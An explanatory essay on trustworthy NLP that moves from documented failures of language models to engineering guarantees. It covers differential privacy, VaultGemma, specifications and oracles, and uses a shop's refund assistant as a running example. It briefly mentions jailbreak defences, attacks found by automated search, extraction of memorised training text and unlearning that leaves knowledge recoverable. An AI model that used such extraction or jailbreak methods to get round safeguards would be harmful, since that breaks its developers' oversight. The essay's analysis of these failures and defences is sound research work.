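# From documented trust failures to engineering guarantees in language models

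## Trustworthy NLP and its record of failures

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language, in tasks such as translation, search, summarising and answering questions. Trustworthy NLP is the study of whether people can rely on the resulting systems. Researchers examine whether a system's output is true, whether the system treats groups of people alike, whether it leaks personal data, and what happens when somebody tries to break it. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

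Research on trustworthy NLP has found many failures but produced far fewer guarantees. A guarantee is a claim that a named system keeps a stated property under stated conditions, with a stated bound and evidence that other people can check. Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers' questions about refunds, and requires that it never state a refund term that is absent from the company's policy. A tester may well catch the model breaking this rule in an afternoon, but showing that it will keep the rule next month with new customers is much harder.

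### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary to come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

To produce text, the software around the model draws one token from the model's probability distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are typically billions of numbers. Developers first adjust the weights so that the model gives high probability to each next token in a huge body of text, then adjust them so that the output looks more like the answers people want.

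Suppose a customer asks how long she has to return a pair of shoes, and the policy allows 30 days. After the words "You can return them within", the model might give "30" a probability of 0.97 and "60" a probability of 0.01, so about one in a hundred customers who ask would read "60". The shop could make the answers repeatable by having the software always choose the most probable token, but then the error would recur every time the most probable token is wrong.

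The last step of the calculation is usually a function called softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero. Under plain sampling, any text is therefore possible, so training alone can make a made-up refund term very rare but can't rule it out. Operators can discard unlikely tokens before sampling, or check the answer with other software before the customer sees it, but both protections come from outside the model. Pasting the policy into the prompt also helps, but only by shifting the probabilities.

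### Six dimensions of trust

Researchers usually divide trustworthiness into aspects they study separately, called trust dimensions. Two benchmarks did much to establish the list. DecodingTrust (Boxin Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT models on toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, fairness and several other dimensions. TrustLLM (Yue Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested more than a dozen models on six dimensions. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) combined the two lists to review six years of the TrustNLP workshop. It merged safety with machine ethics, placed toxicity under fairness, and added explainability, which neither benchmark had tested.

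Their review supplies a documented failure for each of the six resulting dimensions. (Five of these come from the workshop itself; the privacy example comes from a larger conference.)

Failures of truthfulness include false statements and misplaced confidence. Rohith Namboothiri (2026) described an error he calls ghost context, in which a model working from a long text uses evidence from the wrong part of it. The refund assistant would make this error if it gave the customer with the shoes the return period for electronics. Standard measures of faithfulness to a source miss the mistake because that return period does appear in the policy.

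Fairness concerns unequal treatment of social groups. Minh Duc Bui and Katharina von der Wense (2024) studied adapters, small add-on modules that developers train in place of the full model to save time. Accuracy stayed close to that of full training, but the effect on fairness varied by group, and in some settings the adapters amplified an existing bias.

Robustness means that behaviour holds up when the input changes or an attacker manipulates it. Rabinovich and Anaby Tavor (2025) found that models that call outside software functions as tools were brittle when the set of available tools grew.

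On privacy, Yihuai Hong and colleagues (2025) examined "unlearning" methods, which developers use to remove knowledge from a trained model. The methods barely changed the internal vectors that carry the knowledge. They mostly suppressed it when the model answered, so it stayed in the model and could be recovered.

Safety covers harmful content and conformity with human values. Zacharie Bugaud (2026) tested open-weight models across seven ethical domains. The models complied with 15% of requests about human trafficking and 86% of requests about designing surveillance.

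Explainability research tries to establish why a model produced a given output. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. Subramanyam Sahoo and colleagues (2026) examined probes that seemed to distinguish types of reasoning with high accuracy, and found that the probes were detecting the format of the task instead.

### What the workshop review counted

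TrustNLP has met alongside the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main learned society, since 2021. The first edition published 8 papers and the sixth published 41. Gupta and colleagues classified all 144 papers from the six years. One of the researchers labelled each paper from its title and abstract, as did two language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0, under the same instructions. The table gives the final totals and the agreement between the human and each model before the human revised any labels. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

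| Dimension | Papers | κ, human and Sonnet 5 | κ, human and Nova Lite 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 38 | 0.645 | 0.673 |
| Fairness and bias | 30 | 0.892 | 0.782 |
| Explainability | 29 | 0.737 | 0.647 |
| Robustness | 27 | 0.749 | 0.706 |
| Ethics and safety | 20 | 0.532 | 0.506 |
| Privacy | 9 | 0.881 | 0.882 |

The totals come to 153 because a paper can belong to several dimensions, though a few belong to none. All three labellers agreed completely on 87 papers, or 60%. For the rest, the same author looked at the models' suggestions and decided alone.

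Gupta and colleagues also report that the models matched the human on 92.2% and 90.5% of individual decisions. These rates are less impressive than they look, because only 153 of the 864 final answers (six yes-or-no decisions on each of 144 papers) are yes, so a labeller who always answered no would score about 82%. The κ values are a better guide, and they are weakest for safety and truthfulness, two of the dimensions that matter most in the reviewers' later account. The paper also has small inconsistencies, such as a table that lists 13 explainability papers and 9 on safety for 2026, while the text gives 11 and 8.

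The broad trends still hold. Truthfulness had no papers in the first two editions and 27 in the last two. Explainability fell to 2 papers in 2025 and then jumped, as researchers took up methods that intervene on a model's internal parts.

### Four observations about the field

One of the four "structural insights" that Gupta and colleagues draw is that research topics follow events in the wider AI industry. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the next workshop grew from 8 papers to 28, with six each on truthfulness, robustness and privacy. Those three subjects had produced one paper in total over the previous two years. Work on trade-offs came in 2024, after stronger commercial and open models, and work on agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps, often with tools) came after that. The pattern looks real, but it rests on four events that the reviewers picked in hindsight, as they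 acknowledge, and no measurement supports the "stable multi-month research lag" in their conclusion.

They also find that what counts as evidence depends on how people use models. In 2021 and 2022, when researchers had direct access to the model, they wanted to know which words in the input had driven a decision. Once most access was through a company's interface, they turned to scores for factual accuracy and to calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. For agents, the reviewers speak of "trajectory-level safety guarantees", meaning guarantees over a whole sequence of actions. For this they cite Rabinovich and Anaby Tavor's finding that models were brittle when the toolkit grew. That test result is useful, but it is not a guarantee in the sense defined above, and this literature uses the word loosely.

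A model's outputs can suggest that it is fair or has forgotten information when its internal representations show otherwise, as Hong's unlearning study illustrates. This observation has the largest practical consequences, so the reviewers want probes of a model's internals to be a standard part of evaluation. The workshop's 2026 proceedings include a proof that testing outputs alone cannot guarantee how a model will behave after an update.

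Their supporting cases are mixed, though. Three of them are benchmark scores inflated by test questions leaked into training data, attacks found only by automated search, and the growing toolkit. Better external testing can expose at least the last two, so they show that earlier tests were too narrow, which is a weaker point than the one about internals. Sahoo's result counts against the point about internals, because it shows that a probe can mislead just as a benchmark can.

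Finally, DecodingTrust and TrustLLM list the dimensions of trustworthiness, but no theory formalises how they interact. Bui and von der Wense's adapters saved training time but somewhat reduced fairness. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues (2024) found that making a model fairer did not reliably make it more explainable, or vice versa. This matters for the shop because a fix that stops the assistant from inventing refund terms might make it worse for customers who write in a second language, and the existing frameworks would not predict that.

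### Did the field only document failures?

Gupta and colleagues conclude that "documenting failures is not the same as preventing them", and that researchers should identify the ways in which a model must not fail and then verify that it doesn't. The first point is hard to dispute, but it implies that the workshop's papers have mostly documented failures, and nobody counted how many did. The labellers assigned papers to dimensions without recording whether they offered a proof, a bound or a working defence. A paper that proves a limit on how much personal data can leak would get the same "privacy" label as one that extracts phone numbers from a model.

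Some titles in the review's appendix suggest that preventive work exists. The first edition had a paper on the private release of text embeddings (numerical representations of text), and the sixth had one on enforcing least privilege in retrieval, which means letting each part of a system fetch only what it is authorised to see. The titles alone don't show whether either paper contains a guarantee. The workshop has also published defences that prevent some failures without guaranteeing a bound on them. Heegyu Kim and Hyunsouk Cho (2025) had models revise their own answers to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The attacks succeeded less often, although the method could take several rounds and did not work for every model.

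The review also covers only one workshop, and twelve of the review's thirteen authors have edited the workshop's proceedings. They compared its mix of topics with that of 2,169 papers from four larger NLP conferences and found it similar, but they had selected those papers by searching titles for words like "bias", "privacy" and "hallucination", so the choice of words partly shaped the mix. They also note that machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR fall outside their scope, and a researcher with a theorem about neural networks might well submit there first. The thesis seems right about the workshop, but it still needs a count of papers to support it as a claim about language model research in general.

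The limitations that researchers report in their own papers offer a separate, rough check. ACL and EMNLP, two large NLP conferences, began requiring a Limitations section in 2022 and 2023. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen et al., 2026) collected 16,067 of these sections from across NLP, dated 2020 to 2025, and used a language model to sort their contents under codes maintained by humans. The code "theoretical gap", which covers admissions that a paper lacks a formal treatment, theoretical guarantees or an account of what causes its results, applied to 4.32% of papers. A lack of reliable metrics or benchmarks appeared in 4.19%, and weaknesses in measurement, such as unfair comparisons or samples too small for firm conclusions, in 5.96%. One paper can carry several codes, so these percentages can't be added to give a total. By comparison, 62.88% of papers mention limits of scope,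 such as testing only English or only small models.

The 4.32% figure is not reassuring because it measures what authors report, which, as Thaeprasit and colleagues stress, may differ from what is true. Researchers who run benchmarks have little reason to mention that they haven't proved a theorem, so a low figure is what one would expect in a field that has few guarantees and doesn't much expect them. The human agreement check also predates the codes for theoretical gaps and weak measurement, so those two figures are less reliable than they look. Interpretability papers report theoretical gaps 2.77 times as often as an even spread across research areas would predict. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to verify models by examining their internals, because the researchers who study those internals most often say the theory is missing.

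### Failure reports go out of date

Failure reports can also be misused. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) warns that researchers often cite the failures of old, weak models as if they were facts about current ones. Its main example is a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who altered the passages in a reading test to fool models but not people. The score of the best system they tried fell from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages, yet papers kept citing the 2017 result as a limitation of "current" systems. Bowman also sampled ten papers that analysed pretrained models at a 2021 conference. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and the median gap between a model's release and its analysis was nearly three years.

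He worried that researchers who insist a system understands nothing would lose credibility with a company that sees it working well every day, and that the company would then ignore them when they correctly point out that the system is biased. He proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was built to trick that model or one like it.

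*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and could place the tested models on a common capability scale for 12,668 of them. The median paper's models trailed the best public model at the time of testing by 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Among the 746 papers that state when testing took place, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The larger figure may partly reflect estimated test dates, or perhaps careful authors also choose better models. Roughly half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general.

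*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the average age of the newest model a study names rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in mid-2026. Half of the randomised trials that name a model don't specify which version they tested. A guarantee has to be about a named system, so a trial that omits the version can't support one. The workshop's record has a similar problem, because Gupta and colleagues did not note which models the 144 papers tested, so readers of their review can't tell how many of the failures persist.

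Old failure reports are still useful because their tests can be rerun on new systems. One transcript in which the refund assistant offers 60 days refutes the claim that this version never does so, while a thousand clean transcripts would not have proved the claim. The transcript doesn't show that the next version will fail, but the same test can be run on it. Bowman makes much the same point about the 2021 papers that studied only BERT, a model from 2018, since their methods would mostly have run unchanged on newer models with nearly the same design. Failure reports also help people work out what to ask for. A shop that has never heard of ghost context would probably demand that every refund term the assistant gives appear somewhere in the policy. The assistant could meet that demand and still give the customer with the shoes the rule for electronics.

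## What a guarantee states, with privacy as the example

The shop's fear of invented refund terms has a precedent in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its answer, passengers could claim the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt booked two flights at full price, applied for the refund and didn't get it.

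Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, rejected both arguments. He held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason customers should check one part of it against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. The refund assistant could make the same mistake, though, and the shop would probably have to pay too.

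### The six parts of a guarantee

Suppose a vendor offers the shop a guarantee against this. A complete guarantee has six parts, which the table shows for the refund assistant.

| Part | Meaning | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System | The exact thing that the claim covers | Model version, prompt, sampling settings, and any software that checks the answers |
| Property | What must hold | No answer contains a refund term absent from the policy |
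| Conditions | When the claim applies | Messages in English from ordinary customers, under the current policy |
| Bound | How often the property may fail | At most 1 answer in 10,000 |
| Confidence | How far the evidence supports the bound | 95% |
| Evidence | What other people can check | A random sample of real conversations, with somebody's verdict on each answer |

The shop can easily fill in the system, as long as the vendor doesn't replace the model without telling it. It can also easily fill in the bound by working out what errors would cost. If the assistant answers 200,000 refund questions a year, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 20 wrong answers, which at 812 dollars each would cost about 16,000 dollars. Most would cost less, since few customers sue. The ruling doesn't set an acceptable error rate. Rivers asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, and a court might or might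 not accept 20 errors a year as reasonable.

Other industries use much smaller numbers. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed an architect of driver-assistance systems who works to a target of $10^{-8}$ failures per hour, or about one failure in 11,000 years of continuous driving. But a target is only a bound, and setting one doesn't show that a system meets it.

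The property is harder to define. If the policy allows refunds within 30 days, "about a month" may or may not count as a term absent from the policy, and "I'm sure we can sort something out" is even harder to classify. Air Canada's chatbot stated the wrong rule but linked to the right one in the same answer, so the shop also has to decide whether a correct link excuses a false sentence. Rivers thought it didn't. The conditions are easy to write down but difficult to maintain, because customers may try to trick the assistant without warning.

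The bound of 1 in 10,000 is an upper limit on the assistant's error rate. The 95% confidence means that if testers repeated the whole sampling procedure many times, at most 5% of the repetitions would give a bound that was too low. To support this bound, they would need roughly 30,000 random answers with no errors, and someone would have to check each one for the troublesome property. A mathematical proof needs no such percentage, though people can still get the proof or its assumptions wrong.

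### Claims that resemble guarantees

Vendors often offer evidence that lacks one or more of these parts. A benchmark score, such as 98% correct on 500 test questions, gives no bound on the error rate for the shop's customers unless the questions were a random sample of theirs. A red-team report describes what happened when skilled testers tried to make the system fail. If they found no invented refund terms in two weeks, that is encouraging, but how much depends on who they were and what they tried.

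A mitigation lowers the failure rate, but nobody has shown how low it goes. When Moffatt complained, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The update may well have corrected the chatbot's answer about bereavement fares, but it gave no assurance about its answers on missed connections.

NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. This claim sets a very strong bound, but the customer may have no way to check it. NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais et al., 2025) to help organisations assess such claims.

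### How much a guarantee covers

The strictest guarantees hold for every input that meets the conditions. For example, no message in English, however strange, could lead to an invented refund term. A somewhat weaker guarantee limits the probability of failure for every input. Whatever the customer writes, the random draws that select the tokens then have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an invented term.

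A guarantee about the average over a population is weaker still. If the guarantee is that at most 1 in 10,000 answers across all customers is wrong, it could hold even if the few customers who ask about gift cards get a wrong answer every time.

Engineers can also obtain a guarantee by construction, in which the design rules out the failure. The shop could let the model choose among forty paragraphs copied from the policy and have ordinary software display the chosen one. No customer would read an invented term, and the evidence would be a short program any competent programmer could check. The customer with the shoes might still get the paragraph about electronics, because the model chooses which paragraph to show. A guarantee by construction can hold for every input or only with some probability, since "by construction" describes only where the assurance comes from.

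### Differential privacy

Privacy is the clearest case in which researchers turned a documented failure into a guarantee. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that people could extract passages of training text word for word from a language model. If a passage contains someone's phone number, a stranger can get it from the model.

Nobody can list every secret in trillions of tokens of web text, so a developer cannot remove them all. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, does not need such a list. It requires that two training runs, one on the full dataset and one with a single record blanked out, be almost equally likely to produce any given model. Nobody can then learn much about that record by studying the model, whatever the record contains.

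*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual definition. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and every set $S$ of possible outcomes. $S$ might be the set of all models that complete "Her phone number is" with the right digits. The probabilities come from randomness that the developer puts into training on purpose.

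The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much studying the model can change an attacker's odds that a particular record was in the training data. Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that a certain letter was or wasn't in the data, which makes the odds 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, after studying the model, the attacker multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in the inequality. If $\varepsilon=2$ and we ignore $\delta$, this ratio is at most $e^2\approx 7.4$, so the odds can rise to at most 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 88%. An attacker who starts at a probability of 1% can reach at most about 7%.

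An attacker who is 88% sure doesn't sound like much of a success for privacy. It is a worst case, which allows for an attacker who knows every other record, but for a yes-or-no secret, such as whether a clinic treated someone, $\varepsilon=2$ is a fairly loose limit. It works much better for secrets that are hard to guess. If a model trained without a customer's record would print her phone number once in a billion attempts, then the record can raise this to at most about 7.4 in a billion, plus $\delta$. (An attempt here includes a fresh training run.)

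The $\delta$ allows for rare outcomes in which the factor doesn't hold, and it has to be tiny. A procedure that picked one record at random out of a million and published it in full would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta$ equal to one in a million.

### How private training works

The standard method is DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. In ordinary training, the software takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how to change the weights to fit the examples better. It moves the weights a small step in that direction, then repeats with the next batch.

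DP-SGD computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each example and clips it. If the gradient is longer than a limit $C$, the software scales it down to length $C$. A very unusual example, which would normally pull hard on the weights, can then pull no harder than the limit allows. The software next adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise from a normal distribution, and divides by the batch size $B$:

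$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

The noise multiplier $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise relative to the most that one example can contribute. Each step still reveals a little about the examples in its batch, so a program called an accountant adds up the privacy loss over the whole run. If one step can multiply the attacker's odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon_1}$ and the next by at most $e^{\varepsilon_2}$, the two together can multiply them by at most $e^{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}$.

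Adding up the privacy loss from each step gives a valid total, but a looser one than necessary. With a total of 2 over 100,000 steps, each step would be allowed a loss of only 0.00002. Modern accounting methods use more information about each step's loss and, as *LLM-CEG* (2026) notes, get tighter totals than this basic sum. The developer can then reach the same guarantee with less noise, so the improvement doesn't reduce the model's quality.

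The guarantee also depends on how the software chooses its batches. Google's VaultGemma, the main example below, used a noise multiplier of about 0.61, so the noise in any one direction was typically smaller than the largest contribution a single example could make. An attacker who knew which batch held a given example would have a good chance of detecting it. But the software picks batches at random, so the attacker doesn't know which ones contain the example. If training drew on all 13 trillion tokens of the dataset, each example appeared in only about 4 of the 100,000 batches.

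Many programs shuffle the data once and then work through it in order, which is quicker. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Google's software library for private training, warns that this shortcut hardly affects the model's quality but invalidates the privacy guarantee. The paper's greater concern is silent bugs. An ordinary bug usually makes training go badly, so the programmer notices it, but a bug that weakens the privacy protection tends to make training go better because the model can learn more from each example.

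Developers can look for such bugs by planting marked examples in the training data, then attacking their own model to measure how well an attacker can tell which ones the software used. If the measured leakage exceeds the theoretical limit, something is wrong with the code or the calculation. McKenna and colleagues point out that a failed attack doesn't prove the code is right, since a stronger attack might succeed.

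Clipping without noise is an example of a mitigation that falls short of a guarantee. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers in the data used for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Some of these secrets appeared once and others up to 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before a secret and checked whether it produced the secret. The table shows the lowest number of copies at which they recovered at least half of the secrets.

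| Model | No protection | Clipping only | Clipping and noise, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | Never |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | Never |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | Never |
| VaultGemma-1B | Never | Never | Never |

With both clipping and noise, they recovered no secrets. Clipping alone delayed the leak in two of the models, so a tester who stopped at ten copies might have concluded that clipping alone had solved the problem.

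### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 as an open model with about a billion weights. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained it from scratch with DP-SGD in the technical report *VaultGemma*. If only fine-tuning is private, the data from pretraining (the first, general stage of training) remains unprotected, and they warn that calling such a model private can create "a false sense of security".

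The guarantee is $\varepsilon\le 2.0$ and $\delta\le 1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain several short documents or part of a long one. The 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so $\delta$ is slightly more than one divided by the number of sequences. A procedure that published one random sequence in full would therefore meet the guarantee. DP-SGD doesn't publish sequences this way, and the same run would also satisfy a much smaller $\delta$ with a somewhat larger $\varepsilon$, but the stated figures alone don't show either fact.

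Most of the six parts are present. The system is one set of published weights, the property is the inequality, and the confidence needs no percentage because the bound is proved. Outsiders can check only some of the evidence. They can verify the mathematics and read the library's code, but the training data isn't public, so they have to trust that Google ran the training as described. The proof covers the training of the weights but not the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), which Google built without privacy protection.

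The noise meant that training took a lot of computation. It goes into each of the billion weights, and its total length is about 19,000 times the clipping limit $C$. The gradients from a batch of 1,000 examples add up to at most 1,000 times $C$, so they would be lost in the noise. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 examples on average, and the training ran on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. The team chose these settings by building on *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which models the trade-off between computation, privacy and quality. The main practical lesson is to train a much smaller model, with much larger batches, than one would without privacy.

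Private training still lowered the model's quality. VaultGemma scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, against 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of about the same size. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a text, it scored 39.1 against 61.0. The team says VaultGemma is about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. That comparison is fair overall but overstates VaultGemma's performance on HellaSwag, where the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 scored 47.9 in 2019.

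TriviaQA scores probably fell so much because many facts appear in only a few places, and private training can't distinguish a rare fact from a secret. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B. Neither comparison is exact, because Gemma 3 1B had a newer training recipe and Gemma 2 2B is twice VaultGemma's size. The automatic checker also often disagreed with human judges, although the humans found the same overall pattern in a separate test of fine-tuned models.

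So private training left gaps in the model's knowledge, and the model filled them with false statements. In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, using different amounts of noise. At $\varepsilon=13$ or stricter, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 900 times during training. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to other models, and VaultGemma did learn some facts. Still, a shop that used private training to teach an assistant its policy might protect its customers' data but end up with an assistant that invents refund terms more often.

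Nobody appears to have published a larger language model pretrained this way since. McKenna and colleagues report that Google has used differential privacy to fine-tune models with several billion weights, but the only private pretraining they mention is VaultGemma's. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) still presents VaultGemma as the proof that differential privacy works at production scale, then turns to fine-tuning. VaultGemma has a real privacy guarantee, but it is a very small model by current standards.

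### What the guarantee leaves out

Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain the guarantee's main limit in Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*. If a fact appears in only one training sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never saw the sequence, but VaultGemma can generally supply a fact that appears in many sequences.

The protection weakens exponentially as a passage is repeated. Blanking out one copy can change the probabilities by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$, so blanking out all $k$ copies, one at a time, can change them by up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=2$, two copies give a factor of about 55, and seven give about 1.2 million. $\delta$ grows as well. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues included some documents in the training mix up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three, and they count every repeat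 as a separate unit. For a phone number in a document repeated seven times, the once-in-a-billion chance could rise to about 1 in 800 without breaking the guarantee.

That calculation gives the guarantee's upper bound on leakage, and actual leakage may be far lower. In the experiment with planted secrets, 50 copies at $\varepsilon=5$ put the permitted factor at $e^{250}$, which is too large to be a useful limit. Noor and colleagues still recovered nothing, which was a good empirical result that the guarantee did not ensure at 50 copies.

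VaultGemma reproduces some repeated text. Its developers tested about a million samples of training data, giving the model 50 tokens and checking whether it produced the next 50, and found no memorisation. But a random sample consists mostly of passages that occur once, which models seldom memorise. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, chose 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, against 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover such passages. They also couldn't check how often the passages occurred in Google's data, so the count in the Pile is only a rough substitute.

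People usually want to protect a person, whose details may be spread over dozens of sequences. Where a developer knows which records belong to whom, Sinha and McKenna recommend making the user the protected unit. The shop could do this if it fine-tuned its assistant on old customer chats. The two datasets in the definition would then differ in everything one customer had written. This isn't possible with web text because nobody knows whose data is whose. Private training also doesn't protect information that reaches the model later. If the shop pastes a customer's order history into the prompt, the assistant can repeat it to whoever is in the conversation.

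### Why privacy allowed a proof

Differential privacy doesn't depend on what the text means. The inequality compares probabilities across two training runs, so nobody has to decide whether a passage is sensitive, or even what language it is in. This makes a proof possible, but it also means the protected unit is a 1,024-token sequence, whatever it contains, rather than a person or a secret. The refund assistant's property does depend on meaning, because somebody has to judge whether a sentence states a refund term and whether the policy contains that term.

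The training procedure also enforces the property directly. Clipping limits each example's influence regardless of what the example contains or what the network has learned so far, so the proof doesn't require a description of the finished network. No known change to the gradients similarly limits how often the model will invent a return period when it states refund terms.

Finally, the guarantee composes, which means that guarantees for the parts can be combined into one for the whole. The privacy losses from separate training steps add up to a known total. The protection also survives later processing. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* explains that no calculation on the trained model can weaken it without using the private data again. Google could therefore publish VaultGemma's weights without knowing what people would do with them. By contrast, later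 processing can easily make a correct refund answer wrong. A program that shortens the answer to fit a phone screen might drop the words "if unworn", and the customer would then read a refund term that the policy doesn't contain.

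## Writing trust properties as specifications

Google could prove a privacy guarantee for VaultGemma because differential privacy is defined by an inequality that either holds or doesn't. The shop has no such definition for refund terms. It needs a specification, a statement of the property precise enough that any given behaviour either satisfies or violates it. Verification means showing that a system satisfies its specification, so it can't be done without one.

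Some duties are easy to specify. Suppose the assistant can pay refunds itself, and must always find the order before it pays. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, define a safety property for agents as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. The shop's rule would be

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\textit{pay}\rightarrow\textit{order found})$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step". A short program can read the log of the assistant's actions and decide whether it kept the rule.

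Most trust properties depend on what a text means, which is hard to express as a formula. A specification of truthfulness would need some record of what is true, and whether an answer is harmful depends on who is asking and why. SCAI's *Reliability & Trustworthiness*, a statement from the Singapore Conference on AI, adds that generative systems are especially hard to specify because they have many possible outputs.

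Researchers have also put less work into specification than into verification. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 15 were mainly about verification and 8 about specification. Part of the reason may be the effort involved. According to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), writing a precise specification for a program often takes more effort than verifying the program against it.

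### Lists of forbidden answers

The most direct way to write the refund rule is as a set $F$ of forbidden pairs $(x,y)$, where $x$ is a customer's message and $y$ is an answer the shop never wants to give to it. One pair might be "How long do I have to return these shoes?" and "You have 60 days." The assistant satisfies the specification if it never produces a pair in $F$. This form is attractive for proofs because any two people who check a transcript against $F$ will reach the same verdict.

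The shop can't write out the whole list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{250}$ possible messages of 50 tokens, before anyone counts the answers. It has to describe the set by a rule instead, such as forbidding any answer about shoes in which a number other than 30 comes before "days". That rule misses "two months" and "as long as you like". It also forbids "The 60 days on our electronics page don't apply to shoes", which is correct and useful. More patterns would help, but there will always be another way to phrase a wrong answer. (Some researchers forbid regions of embedding space instead of exact wordings, although texts that are close there can differ in meaning.)

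The input $x$ has to be the whole conversation, because a customer may write "How long do I have to return these?" three messages after naming the product.

A forbidden set also does not require the assistant to be useful, so an assistant that answers every customer with "I can't help with that" satisfies the specification. Dantas and colleagues measure the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking the safety property. The shop could set a minimum for this rate alongside its maximum for invented terms.

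### Oracles and their mistakes

The alternative is an oracle, a procedure that takes a message and an answer and decides whether the answer is acceptable. It could be an employee, a program that searches the policy, or another language model. A good oracle recognises "two months" as a return period even if no one has listed the phrase.

Using an oracle changes the specification. The shop wanted answers with no invented refund terms, but it can now verify only that the oracle accepts them. An oracle that only checks whether each return period appears somewhere in the policy will miss ghost context, such as the electronics return period given to the customer with the shoes. A better oracle would also check that the period applies to the product, but it would still have to determine whether "I'm sure we can sort something out" counts as an invented refund term.

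A guarantee relative to an oracle inherits these mistakes, and a little algebra shows by how much. Let $v$ be the true rate of violations and $m$ the share of violations that the oracle misses. The oracle then catches violations at a rate of $v(1-m)$, and these are among the answers it rejects. If testers have shown that it rejects at most a share $b$ of all answers, then

$$v\le\frac{b}{1-m}$$

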